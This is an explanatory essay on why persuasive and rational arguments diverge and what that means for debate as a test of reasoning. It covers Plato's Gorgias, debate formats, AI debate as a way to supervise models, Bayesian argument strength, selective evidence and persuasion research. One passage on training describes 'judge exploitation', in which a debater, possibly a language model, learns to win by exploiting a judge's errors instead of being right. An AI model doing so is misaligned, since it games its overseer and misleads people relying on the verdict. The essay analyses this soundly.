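# Why persuasive argument and rational argument come apart, and how this limits debate as a test of reasoning

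## Persuasive argument, rational argument and debate

An argument is a set of statements in which some, the premises, serve as reasons for another, the conclusion. It can persuade the people who hear it, and it can give them good reason to accept the conclusion. Greek philosophers already knew that an argument may do one without the other. This difference matters for debate, a contest in which speakers argue opposite sides of a question before an audience or a judge. Schools and universities run debates to teach reasoning, public forums stage them to air political disputes, and AI researchers have tested them as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. In each case, people treat the outcome of a persuasion contest as a sign of something else, such as a true answer or clear thinking.

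### The basic terms

The word "argument" has two senses. In *Argumentation*, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson starts with the everyday quarrel, where arguing well means getting the better of an opponent, sometimes by gathering the evidence for one position and ignoring the rest. He contrasts this with a more philosophical sense, in which arguing well means judging evidence on its merits and accepting whatever conclusion it supports. The scholarly definitions he collects differ in the same way. Robert Nozick described arguing as trying to make people believe something whether they want to or not, while Frans van Eemeren wrote of convincing a rational judge.

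Logicians call a deductive argument valid if its conclusion cannot be false while its premises are all true. Validity concerns only the link between premises and conclusion, so a valid argument can have a false conclusion if one of its premises is false. For example, "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, but its conclusion is false because some birds, including penguins, cannot fly. A sound argument is a valid one whose premises are all true, so its conclusion must be true.

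A rational argument gives a listener good reason to become more confident in its conclusion, by as much as the speaker intends. This standard differs from soundness. Dark clouds are a good reason to expect rain, although the inference is not valid, since the rain may never come. Conversely, the argument "The treasure is in the cave, and nothing in the cave is on the beach, so the treasure is not on the beach" may be sound, but it gives no reason to believe its conclusion to a listener who has no idea where the treasure is and no grounds for trusting the speaker. The degree of confidence also matters. Dark clouds can justify carrying an umbrella but not certainty about a flood, so an argument from the clouds to that certainty would not be rational.

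A persuasive argument moves its audience towards its conclusion. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Persuasion*, the philosopher Robin McKenna (2025) calls persuasion a success term, meaning that a speaker who tries to persuade and fails has only attempted it. Whether an argument is persuasive therefore depends on who hears it and how they respond. Whether it is rational depends on what the listener already knows, but not on whether the listener is persuaded.

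An argument can be rational, persuasive, both or neither, and buying a used car can involve all four cases. A mechanic shows a buyer that rust has eaten through the frame, and she decides against the car. This argument is rational and persuasive. The mechanic shows the same rust to her brother, but he loves the colour and still wants the car, so for him the argument is rational but unpersuasive. The seller then tells a third customer about an uncle who drove the same model for twenty years without a breakdown, and the customer concludes that this car will last too. That argument is persuasive but not rational, because one car's record is very weak evidence about another, and the seller would not have mentioned the uncle if his car had broken down every winter. Finally, the seller points out that the digits on the number plate add up to seven, which is neither rational nor persuasive because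 it has no bearing on the car's quality and convinces no one.

Even in the first combination, the listener may not have been persuaded by the argument's reasons. McKenna borrows a definition of rational persuasion from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas, on which the speaker changes the listener's attitude only by giving reasons, the listener changes it because he or she recognises those reasons, and the speaker intends all of this. Suppose the buyer had turned the car down because the mechanic had an honest face. She would have heard a rational argument and reached its conclusion, but not because of its reasons. Her decision alone would not show whether those reasons persuaded her, just as a judge's verdict alone does not show whether the reasons given in a debate persuaded the judge.

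A sober tone does not separate rational from non-rational argument either. McKenna gives the example of a film that shows the horrors of factory farming with hardly any commentary. The film-makers never state a premise, yet a viewer who changes their mind may be responding as rationally as someone who reads the case in numbered steps. A historian, by contrast, can write in a neutral, factual style while picking only the facts that flatter a favourite figure. These facts are selected evidence, meaning evidence that a speaker chose because it favours one side. Every item may be true and relevant, but readers who mistake the selection for the whole record will still be misled.

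### The orator and the doctor

Plato's *Gorgias* (around 380 BC, translated by W. R. M. Lamb in 1925) contains the classic statement of the problem. Gorgias, a celebrated teacher of rhetoric, tells Socrates that he used to visit patients with his brother, a doctor, and could persuade them to accept medicine or surgery when his brother could not. He also claims that if an orator and a doctor went to any city and competed in speeches before the Assembly for the post of physician, the orator would get the job if he wanted it.

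These two stories differ more than Gorgias admits. At the bedside, the doctor uses medical knowledge to choose the treatment and the orator only persuades the patient to accept it, so the patient agrees to something good reasons already supported. Before the Assembly, the orator has no medical knowledge to rely on, and the city ends up with a physician who cannot treat anyone.

Socrates challenges Gorgias's boast by asking who the audience is. He gets Gorgias to agree that some persuasion produces knowledge and some produces only belief, and that orators produce only belief, because nobody could teach so many people about important matters in a short time. Gorgias also concedes that "to the crowd" means "to the ignorant", and that the orator would not be more convincing than the doctor to people who know medicine. It follows that a man without knowledge can persuade other people without knowledge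 better than an expert can. Socrates later says that if a cook and a doctor had to compete before boys, or men as foolish as boys, over which foods are wholesome, the doctor would starve.

The case depends on several conditions. The listeners cannot assess medical claims and have little time to learn. They judge only by the speeches, and nobody in the story asks which candidate has cured anyone or consults a second doctor. The orator is also a trained speaker and the doctor is not, so the story leaves open how a doctor with equal training would fare. Socrates observes that cities appointing doctors or shipbuilders look for the most skilful candidate and don't need an orator's advice. Gorgias replies that Athens built its walls and harbours on the advice of the politicians Themistocles and Pericles, not of its craftsmen. All of this is anecdote, and Plato wrote both men's lines. It makes it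 plausible that the better-informed side can lose when listeners are ignorant and speakers are unequally skilled, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Plato's pupil Aristotle was more optimistic, holding that true claims are by nature easier to argue for.

### Forms of judged debate

Modern debating resembles the contest before the Assembly, but with rules. In a judged debate, speakers argue opposite sides and a third party decides who wins. Debaters must often defend an assigned side, whatever they believe.

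British Parliamentary debate is the format of the World Universities Debating Championships (WUDC). Four teams of two compete, two for the motion and two against. The organisers announce the motion and each team's position fifteen minutes before the start, and partners prepare without outside help. Each speaker gets seven minutes, and a panel ranks the teams from first to fourth. The Oxford Union, which uses the format in its schools' competition, tells entrants that they will sometimes have to argue for a position they disagree with, and that a motion has no "correct" answer.

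The panel ranks teams by persuasiveness, but in an unusual sense of the word. WUDC's *Debating and Judging Manual* (2023), which WUDC treats as the authority on the format, began as a text that adjudicators compiled for the 2015 championships. Later adjudicators have revised it, most recently for the 2026 championships in Sofia. The 2015 text asked judges to put themselves in the place of an "ordinary intelligent voter", who follows the news, has no settled view on the motion and does not fall for sophistry or fallacies. It acknowledged that most real people, and perhaps all, are unlike this voter. Judges may not reward irrational rabble-rousing on the grounds that the voter would have fallen for it. They assess the plausible reasons a team gives for thinking its claims true and important, and how clearly and forcefully the team explains them.

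This comes close to judging rational argument under the name of persuasion. But one rule requires judges to keep to the material the speakers present, unless it patently contradicts common knowledge or is otherwise wildly implausible. A believable false claim that no opponent challenges can therefore earn credit, even from a judge who follows the rules perfectly.

American policy debate relies far more on research. Two teams of two argue over a question of government policy that stays the same for a whole academic year, according to *Choosing Competition Events* from the National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), the largest body for school debating in the United States. The affirmative team proposes a plan and the negative team argues against it. Tournaments assign the sides before each round, and the NSDA's *High School Unified Manual* (2026) requires every team to debate both. Each debater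 gives an eight-minute opening speech and a five-minute rebuttal, with three-minute periods of cross-examination in between, for a total of 64 minutes of speaking and questioning per round. A judge then votes for one of the teams. The NSDA's *Policy Debate Textbook* tells newcomers to expect four to eight rounds at a tournament.

The audience often decides who wins a public debate. At Open to Debate, an American series, listeners vote for, against or undecided before the speeches and again afterwards, and the side that gains more support wins. Open to Debate's *What Is The Oxford-Style Debate Format?* gives the example of a motion that globalization had undermined America's working class. Opposition rose from 45 to 61 per cent, and the opponents won.

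Of these formats, the before-and-after vote comes closest to measuring only persuasive argument, but it can produce odd winners. In Munk Debates' *U.S. Election Debate*, on Donald Trump's candidacy, the side arguing for him won by raising its share from 14 to 20 per cent, although 80 per cent of the audience still voted against it. In 2025 a swing of one point decided the Munk Debate on Trump's America. The economist Bryan Caplan won an immigration debate under this method, but in *Krikorian-Caplan Debate Results* he calls it deeply flawed because a speaker whose position nobody holds at the start cannot lose. Voters can also cheat by voting against their own side beforehand and for it afterwards, which adds to its gain. Epstein, who runs the Soho Forum debate series, accepts in *Note from Gene Epstein About the Voting Results* that people can game its vote, but he believes the vast majority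 vote sincerely.

In AI debate, two language models, often copies of the same one, argue for rival answers to a question, and a judge, who may be a person or another model, picks one. Researchers at OpenAI proposed the format in 2018, hoping that a judge could supervise debaters who know more than the judge does. To test this, experimenters often withhold something from the judge, such as a text both debaters have read. They also tend to pick questions whose answers they know, so that they can count how often the judge is right. This method can't measure the accuracy of a tournament panel when the motion has no agreed answer.

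### Three uses of debate

Socrates tells Gorgias that he is just as glad to be refuted as to refute someone else, and that being refuted does him more good because it rids him of a false belief. A debater with an assigned side has to resist being refuted, because conceding the main point means losing the round. Nickerson reports Maarten Henket's related distinction between solving a conflict of opinion, which requires the parties to agree, and settling it, which requires only a final decision. Courts mostly settle conflicts, and so do debate judges.

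People want more from a debate than a decision. They may want the right answer, in which case a debate is good if the judge believes the truth afterwards. They may want to measure how well the debaters reason, as a coach does when picking a team. Or they may want debating to train people or AI models to reason better, in which case the test is how well the debaters reason afterwards, including when there is no opponent or judge.

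A debate can reliably identify the true answer without identifying the better debater, or the reverse. Suppose a question has one true answer, and a coin toss decides which of two debaters has to defend it. If the judge is perfect and the true side always wins, the coin toss determines the winner. A brilliant debater and a hopeless one will each win about half their rounds, so their records don't show who reasons better. If instead the better debater always wins, from either side, the records identify the better debater, but the true side wins only half the time, so the verdict is no better a guide to the truth than a coin toss.

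Real debates fall somewhere in between, and organisers have partial remedies. Making every pair argue both sides, as in policy debate, evens out the luck of which side they are given over a tournament. Judges can also mark the speeches separately from the result, as at WUDC, where each speaker gets a mark out of 100. But such marks measure reasoning only if reasoning is what impresses the judges, and a fluent speaker with a stock of tricks may score well too.

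Whether debate measures reasoning is also a separate question from whether it improves reasoning. If clear thinkers are the ones who join debating societies and win, winning will be a sign of clear thinking even if debating taught them nothing. Conversely, students who spend a year researching both sides of one policy might learn to reason better from the research, even if the judges' votes were close to random.

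Training can even undermine the other two uses. A debater, whether a person or a language model, learns what a judge rewards by practising repeatedly in front of that judge. If the judge makes systematic errors, the debater also learns to win by using those errors instead of by being right, which is called judge exploitation. The judge's verdicts may therefore be a fair guide to the truth when debaters are novices but a poor one once they are experts, even though the judge has not changed.

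## When an argument ought to change a listener's mind

Persuasion researchers often choose the "strong" arguments for an experiment by asking participants which ones seem strong. In *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation*, the psychologist Ulrike Hahn (2020) objects that this shows which arguments those people found strong, but not whether they were right. Comparing persuasive with rational argument requires a standard that does not depend on who was persuaded. Hahn and her colleague Mike Oaksford take their standard from probability theory.

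### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule is a theorem about how far a piece of evidence should change someone's confidence in a claim. It is simplest in terms of odds. A probability of 0.8, for example, is the same as odds of 4 to 1. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the listener's odds before hearing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

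Suppose one in five used cars of a certain model has a failing gearbox, so the prior odds of failure are 1 to 4. On a test drive, a buyer hears a grinding noise. If 80 per cent of failing gearboxes grind and only 10 per cent of healthy ones do, the likelihood ratio is 8. Multiplying the prior odds by 8 gives odds of 8 to 4, or a probability of two thirds. If healthy gearboxes made the noise just as often, the ratio would be 1 and the noise should not change her mind, however alarming it sounded. Evidence need not cause what it supports, or be caused by it. Hahn's example is shoe size, which is evidence of how well a child reads because both increase with age.

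On this account, an argument is rational if its likelihood ratio is large enough to justify the change of mind that the speaker wants. Hahn gives two reasons why people's beliefs should follow the rule, one about betting and one about accuracy. For the first, imagine a man who gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain a probability of 0.5. Given those probabilities, he should pay 70p for a ticket worth £1 if it rains and 50p for a ticket worth £1 if it doesn't. If he buys both, he spends £1.20 and gets back £1, whatever the weather.

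His forecasts are also less accurate than they could be. A common measure of inaccuracy is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. His two forecasts have a total error of 0.34 if it rains and 0.74 if it stays dry. Had he said 0.6 and 0.4, the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, so he would have done better either way. Hahn cites formal results that extend this to changes of mind, showing that people who want to keep this kind of error low should update by Bayes' rule.

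Bayes' rule does not determine a listener's starting beliefs, so someone with strange but consistent beliefs can update correctly and still end up believing something false. Enough shared evidence will usually make the beliefs of people with different priors converge, as Hahn and Oaksford (2006) point out in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*. But it can't change the mind of someone who starts at a probability of exactly 0 or 1, because odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio.

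Critics also complain that nobody has exact probabilities for everyday claims. Hahn and Oaksford reply that rough ones will often do, just as we often don't need to measure a length to a hundredth of a centimetre. This seems right for gearboxes and drug trials, but less so for a political debate, where a listener may not know whether a statistic is more probable if the motion is true or if it is false.

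### Fallacies as weak arguments

Logic textbooks classify many bad arguments by their form. An argument from ignorance treats the lack of evidence against a claim as evidence for it. A standard example is that ghosts must exist because nobody has proved that they don't. But people use the same form of argument when they take a medicine because trials found no serious side effects. Neither argument is deductively valid, so invalidity cannot explain why the ghost argument is worse.

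Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, hold that the textbook examples are weak because of their content. Suppose a trial detects 90 per cent of toxic drugs and wrongly flags 5 per cent of safe ones. A clean result has a probability of 0.95 if the drug is safe and 0.1 if it is toxic, so it favours safety by a ratio of 9.5. Without a trial, nobody would have found side effects whether the drug was safe or not, so the ratio would be 1.

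The ghost argument is close to the case with no trial. Even if ghosts do not exist, it is hard to see how anyone could have proved that, so the lack of a proof is almost as probable if they do not exist as if they do. Most people also start out believing that ghosts are very improbable.

The trial numbers also show why evidence of harm is often stronger than evidence of safety. A toxic result is 18 times as likely if the drug is toxic (probability 0.9) as if it is safe (0.05). Hahn and Oaksford say that positive results are stronger evidence than negative ones for a wide variety of clinical and psychological tests.

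Other supposed fallacies vary in strength for similar reasons. An appeal to authority is strong if the authority would probably not have made the claim had it been false, as with an expert speaking on her own subject, but worthless if the authority would have made it whether or not it was true. A slippery-slope argument warns that one step will lead to something bad, so its strength depends on how probable and how bad that outcome is. Hahn and Oaksford give the example of opposing a ban on private automatic weapons because it would be the first step to a communist state. This argument is weak because the ban is so unlikely to lead to one. They also compare two objections to legalising cannabis, that it will increase heroin use and that it will increase listening to reggae. Even if both predictions are equally probable, the heroin objection is much stronger because few people think listening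 to more reggae is harmful.

Circular arguments also show that soundness is not enough. "God exists, because God exists" is deductively valid, and if God exists, it is also sound. But nobody can accept the premise without already accepting the conclusion, so the argument gives no one a reason to become more confident that God exists.

In *The rationality of informal argumentation* (2007), Hahn and Oaksford report experiments testing whether people's ratings of arguments from ignorance, circular arguments and slippery slopes depend on the factors a Bayesian account predicts. They conclude that Bayesian accounts of reasoning can extend to argument in general. The theory is still incomplete. Hahn wrote in 2020 that only a handful of fallacies had received a detailed probabilistic analysis, while the literature lists more than sixty patterns of informal argument. But if she and Oaksford are right,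 a debater can't refute an argument just by naming the fallacy. Someone who objects to a slippery slope, for example, has to explain why the first step probably won't lead to the last.

### Selected evidence

In a debate, the speakers choose which evidence the listener hears, and this affects how much that evidence should change the listener's mind. Suppose ten studies have tested a new way of teaching children to read. Each study has a 0.6 probability of favouring the method if it works and 0.4 if it doesn't, independently of the others. The listener starts out believing there is a 0.5 probability that the method works. An advocate of the method has read all ten studies but has time to describe only three. She picks three favourable ones and describes them accurately.

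One listener treats the three studies as a random sample. Each study has a likelihood ratio of 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so together they have a ratio of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3.375. His odds rise from 1:1 to 3.375:1, a probability of about 0.77.

His neighbour knows that the advocate would have given this kind of speech whenever at least three of the ten studies were favourable, so the neighbour learns only that at least three were. The probability of that is 0.988 if the method works and 0.833 if it doesn't. The ratio is about 1.19, so the neighbour's probability that the method works rises only to about 0.54.

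The result depends heavily on how many studies she had to choose from:

| Studies available | Chance of at least three favourable if the method works | Chance if it doesn't | Likelihood ratio | Listener's probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.064 | 3.375 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.683 | 0.317 | 2.15 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.988 | 0.833 | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| 20 | above 0.999 | 0.996 | 1.004 | 0.50 |

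If only three studies exist, the advocate left nothing out and the listener is right to trust her. If twenty exist, she could almost always have found three that support her claim, so her speech is very little evidence for it. If ten exist, her argument justifies raising the listener's confidence from 0.50 to 0.54. If she wants to raise it to 0.77 in that case, her argument is not rational, even though every sentence in it is true.

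In *The Bottom Line*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines two sealed boxes, one containing a diamond, and various signs that give some indication of which. A "clever arguer" offers to argue for whichever owner pays more, and the owner of box B wins the bidding. The arguer first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with signs that favour box B. A curious inquirer instead lists the signs on both boxes, and only then writes down a probability based on them. Because the arguer's conclusion depends on who paid more, it is no evidence of where the diamond is if the owners know nothing about the signs.

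The arguer's page as a whole can still be useful evidence to someone who has never seen the boxes. In the example of the ten studies, the advocate's recommendation has a likelihood ratio of 1, because she would have recommended the method in any case. But her speech as a whole has a ratio of 1.19, because she could not have described three favourable studies if fewer than three existed.

Yudkowsky's *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* (2007) explains how a listener should account for a speaker's selection of evidence. In its example, a coin is equally likely to be biased two to one towards heads or two to one towards tails. Someone tosses it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth tosses came up heads. If the speaker had decided beforehand to report those three tosses whatever they showed, the odds are 8 to 1 that the coin favours heads. If the speaker's rule was to report every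 head and no tails, the other seven tosses were tails, and the odds are 16 to 1 that the coin favours tails. The listener should therefore consider how probable it was that this speaker would say these words, as well as how probable the reported facts were. The listener can infer bad news from an advocate's silence, as with the seven tails, only if they know that the advocate would have reported good news.

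Real listeners often fail to allow for selection. In an experiment by the economist Benjamin Enke, reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), a substantial fraction of participants treated the average of the information in front of them as the average of the whole population. The trusting listener makes the same mistake in arriving at 0.77. *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) tested a set-up even closer to the example, in which an informed sender chooses verifiable evidence from a larger pool to influence a receiver. The results confirmed the main qualitative predictions of the theory.

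Yudkowsky warns against using a speaker's selection of evidence as an excuse to dismiss every unwelcome argument. A listener who already knows the subject well has probably heard the best evidence for their own side, so they have no reason to suppose that the speaker is hiding more of it, and they should count the unwelcome facts in full. Discounting the speaker's evidence makes most sense for someone who is new to the question and has heard only one side.

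### Why good arguments can fail

A reasonable listener can fully understand a rational argument and still reject its conclusion. If the prior odds of a claim are 1 to 1,000 and the argument has a likelihood ratio of 20, the posterior odds are 20 to 1,000, a probability of about 2 per cent. The argument is strong, but the listener is right to think the claim is still very probably false. Hahn and Oaksford therefore distinguish how convinced an argument leaves someone from how far it moved them. People with different priors can agree about how far an argument moved them and still disagree about how convincing it left the claim. An audience vote on a motion can miss such a shift because it records a change only when someone's vote changes.

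A listener may also have heard the evidence before, so that the prior already includes it and it should not count twice. Or the argument may depend on a premise that the listener doubts. Hahn and Oaksford borrow an example about abortion: killing a living human being is always bad, abortion kills a living human being, so abortion is bad. This may be proof enough for a listener who already counts a fetus as a living human being, but it proves very little to one who doesn't.

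Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View*, offer a small mathematical model of how disagreement about one belief can carry over to another. The evidence E bears on a mediating belief M, such as whether a source is reliable, and M bears on the conclusion P. The evidence affects P only through M. Two people agree on how probable P is if M is true and if M is false, but they start with different probabilities for M. After they see the same evidence, the gap between them on P is:

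gap on P = [P(P if M is true) − P(P if M is false)] × gap on M

For example, Anna and Ben are arguing about whether a drug works (P). They agree that P has probability 0.9 if the maker ran its trial honestly (M) and 0.3 if it didn't. Anna thinks the trial was honest with probability 0.8, and Ben with probability 0.2. An auditor then reports finding no irregularities (E), which both consider three times as probable if the trial was honest as if it wasn't. Anna's probability for M rises to 0.92 and Ben's to 0.43. Anna now thinks the drug works with probability 0.85 and Ben with probability 0.56, though neither has made a mistake. If Ben had started with a probability of 0.5 for M, he would have reached 0.75 for P, and most of their disagreement would have disappeared.

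Freeborn and colleagues are not quite right that narrowing the prior gap on M guarantees a proportional reduction in the final gap on P. If Ben's prior moves towards Anna's and hers doesn't change, the final gap must shrink, but generally not in proportion. If both priors change, the final gap can even grow while the prior gap narrows. For example, if their priors on M change from 0.9 and 0.5 to 0.4 and 0.1, the prior gap narrows from 0.4 to 0.3, but the gap on M after evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9 grows from 0.09 to 0.36.

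Two people in the model also cannot move in opposite directions, because both read the evidence as favouring M. Freeborn and colleagues apply the model to the US Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh both testified. Before the hearing, 42 per cent of the public did not know which to believe. Days later only 22 per cent were undecided, and 73 per cent of Democrats believed Ford while 74 per cent of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. If some people took the testimony as support for Ford and others took it as support for Kavanaugh, explaining the split requires a larger network of beliefs. Freeborn and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such networks can lead perfectly rational people to polarise.

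### Concession and persuasion on ChangeMyView

If disagreement often comes from background beliefs, a speaker may do better to start with something the listener already accepts. Freeborn and colleagues looked for this pattern on ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who changes their mind awards the successful reply a badge called a delta. The data came from *Winning Arguments* (Tan, Niculae and colleagues, 2016) and covered 3,051 discussions with 293,297 comments.

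A language model read part of each discussion and forecast whether the poster would eventually award a delta. A separate procedure, also using language models, labelled the replies for ten kinds of rhetorical strategy. Freeborn and colleagues then fitted a statistical model that predicted deltas from the forecasts and the labels together. A positive coefficient means that replies using the strategy were more likely to earn a delta, allowing for the other terms in the model:

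| Strategy | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Conceding and compromising | +0.86 |
| Building empathy and rapport | +0.39 |
| Establishing credibility and authority | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Emotional appeals | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Using logical reasoning and evidence | −0.16 |
| Challenging assumptions and arguments | −0.37 |
| Deflecting and diverting attention | −0.48 |

Three other strategies, including offering alternative perspectives, had small negative coefficients that were not significant. Each strategy's effect can vary with the forecast in the statistical model, so the coefficients do not give one fixed change in the chance of a delta.

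One discussion in the data was about whether a well-paid but unpleasant job is better than an enjoyable one that pays less. An unsuccessful reply began by telling the poster that he had left happiness out of his cost-benefit analysis. In the successful thread, the person replying first agreed that they too would probably be happier moving from a fun job at $25,000 to a dull one at $70,000. They then argued that money matters less once a person is comfortable, and described turning down a better-paid offer. Freeborn and colleagues interpret the opening concession as bringing the two people closer on a mediating belief, so that the poster could take the later evidence seriously.

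The three-node model doesn't quite support this reading. When a speaker says "you're right", the speaker moves towards the listener, which narrows the gap between them but leaves the listener's own probabilities unchanged. To change the listener's mind about the conclusion, the concession has to change something the listener believes, such as whether the speaker is fair-minded. Freeborn and colleagues plausibly suggest that concession and empathy lower people's guard in this way, but this is an addition to the mathematics.

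Concession may also predict deltas for more ordinary reasons. People may find it easier to concede something to a poster who is already half persuaded. Replies that concede something may be longer, more polite or more common on topics where people change their minds easily. Freeborn and colleagues had not yet controlled for length, topic or position in the thread. Posters on ChangeMyView, unlike most audiences, have also volunteered to have their views challenged.

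The labels are a further weakness. Freeborn and colleagues checked 200 replies by hand and found the labels for concession and challenge convincing and those for empathy moderately so, but they had not finished a formal comparison between human annotators. They argue that noisy labels should make the associations look weaker than they are. That holds for random errors, but a language model might also tend to label persuasive-sounding replies as concessions, which would make the association look stronger. In a companion paper, *Change My View?* (2026), the same researchers report that the model's forecasts, even after adjustment, did slightly worse than a simple reference forecast, so improving on the model's forecasts is a fairly undemanding test.

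The coefficient of −0.16 for logical reasoning and evidence means that replies with this label were slightly less likely to earn a delta, other things in the model being equal. It does not show that good reasoning puts people off, because the label covers analogies, data, statistics and appeals to logic whether the reply used them well or badly. Citing evidence and quoting sources fall under a separate label, credibility, which had a slightly positive coefficient.

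### Epistemic learned helplessness

All of this assumes that listeners can tell roughly how strong an argument is. In *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander considers what to do when they can't. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around cosmic catastrophes, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found them obviously right, then the rebuttals to the rebuttals, and so on for several more rounds. He stopped going back and forth after reading other pseudohistorians, who each had an apparently unbeatable case but contradicted one another. For example, Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit.

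His argument runs as follows:

1. In ancient history, false arguments seem just as convincing to him as true ones.
2. If so, the fact that an argument convinces him has a likelihood ratio of 1.
3. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1 should not change anyone's mind.
4. Learning enough to judge the arguments properly would take decades, which he does not want to spend.
5. Professional archaeologists are a better guide to ancient history than the authors of these books.

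So he should accept the professors' view and keep it, even when he cannot say what is wrong with the argument against it. Alexander thinks most people should do the same on most subjects, because otherwise any politician or smooth-talking salesman could argue them into anything.

The third premise follows from Bayes' rule, and the fourth is a choice about how to spend time. The argument depends mostly on the first. His experience with rival theories shows that he is easily fooled about ancient history, but not that false arguments convince him exactly as often as true ones. If 90 per cent of true arguments and 80 per cent of false ones would convince him, the likelihood ratio would be 1.125, and a convincing argument would raise a theory's probability from 1 per cent to about 1.1 per cent. That increase is enough to undermine his refusal to admit "even the slightest possibility" of being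 wrong, but it makes almost no practical difference. Selection also supports him, because the pseudohistory that reaches a general reader has often beaten a great deal of less convincing pseudohistory, so the fact that it is convincing is weak evidence that it is true.

An obvious objection to this policy is that it blocks true arguments as effectively as false ones. A listener who never yields to a surprising argument keeps the beliefs they began with, which depend on where they grew up. Alexander notes that in some circles, the claim that astrology doesn't work sounds weird. If everyone followed the policy, nobody would find the mistakes in the accepted view. He concedes this, and says he is glad that some people never learn to be helpless, since only they can discover that something basic is wrong.

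His answer is, in effect, that a few people should assess strange arguments while the rest wait for the results. He praises doctors who ignore exciting new studies until further studies and reviews have checked them. A true idea can still gain acceptance this way, but slowly, and only if the specialists are willing to consider it. The policy is therefore most dangerous in fields where experts have stopped testing and correcting their views, and an outsider may find it hard to tell which fields those are.

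Debate judges cannot easily follow Alexander's advice. For example, the WUDC rule about keeping to the speakers' material stops a judge from deferring to the professors. A judge who knows little about the subject still has to rank the teams, and may have little to judge by except how convincing they sounded.

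## What makes arguments persuasive in experiments

Advocates may fear that they will lose support if they argue responsibly. Listeners may resent being told what to conclude. Each premise a speaker spells out gives them something else to dispute, and mentioning an objection may raise a doubt they didn't have before. If these fears are right, making an argument more rational can make it less persuasive. Researchers have tested them in many experiments, most of which give people different versions of the same message and compare how much they agree with it afterwards.

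### The elaboration likelihood model

The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo proposed the best-known theory of when good arguments persuade, the elaboration likelihood model. "Elaboration" here means thinking about the issue a message raises. A listener who thinks hard examines the arguments and accepts the conclusion if they seem good, which Petty and Cacioppo call the central route to persuasion. On the peripheral route, a listener who gives the issue little thought relies on a surface cue, such as the speaker's credentials or the number of people who agree. The two routes are the ends of a continuum.

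How hard someone thinks depends on motivation and ability. People have more reason to examine a seller's arguments when buying a house than when buying detergent. But even a motivated listener can't assess an argument if it is too difficult or something keeps distracting them.

Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, tested the theory on 145 students at the University of Missouri. Each student heard a recording arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating. Half had read that the requirement might start the following year, when it could affect them, and half had read that it might start in ten years. Half believed the recording was based on a report by the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, led by a Princeton professor, and half believed a class at a local high school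 had written the report.

The arguments also varied in strength. The strong version used statistics and other data, such as the claim that such exams had reversed a fall in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and examples, such as a friend of the author who had taken one of these exams and now had a prestigious academic job. Both versions contained eight arguments and were equally long.

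The table gives each group's average attitude to the exam, on a scale where one unit is about one standard deviation. A comparison group that heard no message averaged −0.18.

| When the exam might start | Source | Strong arguments | Weak arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Carnegie Commission | 0.64 | −0.38 |
| Next year | High school class | 0.61 | −0.58 |
| In ten years | Carnegie Commission | 0.40 | 0.25 |
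| In ten years | High school class | −0.12 | −0.64 |

When the exam was planned for the next year and might affect the students themselves, strong arguments scored about 1.1 units higher than weak ones, and the expert source added only about 0.1. When the exam was ten years away, the expert source added about 0.7 and strong arguments about 0.3. In that case, weak arguments from the expert source, the Commission, scored higher than strong ones from the school class, although the difference was not statistically significant. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments about an exam the next year differed significantly from the students who had heard nothing.

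Relying on a cue can be rational. A commission of education specialists is probably less likely than a school class to recommend a bad exam, so its support is some evidence that the exam is a good idea. A student who will leave long before the exam is introduced also has little reason to check the details. The model therefore distinguishes listeners by how much they think about the arguments, not by how rational they are.

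*Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness* (Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann) found the same pattern with magazine advertisements endorsed by sports celebrities or ordinary citizens. Carpenter's 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly confirmed the model's central prediction, according to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*. Critics dispute whether there are two routes. *Persuasion by a Single Route* (Kruglanski and Thompson, 1999) proposed a rival theory with one process for both easy information, such as a job title, and harder information, such as a long argument. On either theory, arguments can matter more when people think harder, but it does not follow that those people recognise rational arguments.

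### How researchers choose strong arguments

Petty and colleagues used a pretest to sort arguments into pools. They chose their strong arguments from those that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts, and their weak ones from those that had prompted mostly counterarguments. Petty and Cacioppo later defined strong and weak messages this way, which makes it almost true by definition that people who think about the arguments will prefer the strong ones. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe compared this to discovering that bachelors are unmarried. If thoughtful listeners had not preferred the strong arguments, the researchers could have kept the theory and concluded that they had picked the wrong arguments.

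The 1981 experiment still showed that the same arguments had much less effect when the exam was ten years away, a result the definition did not guarantee. But it could not establish that listeners detect sound reasoning, because an attractive fallacy would have passed the pretest as a strong argument.

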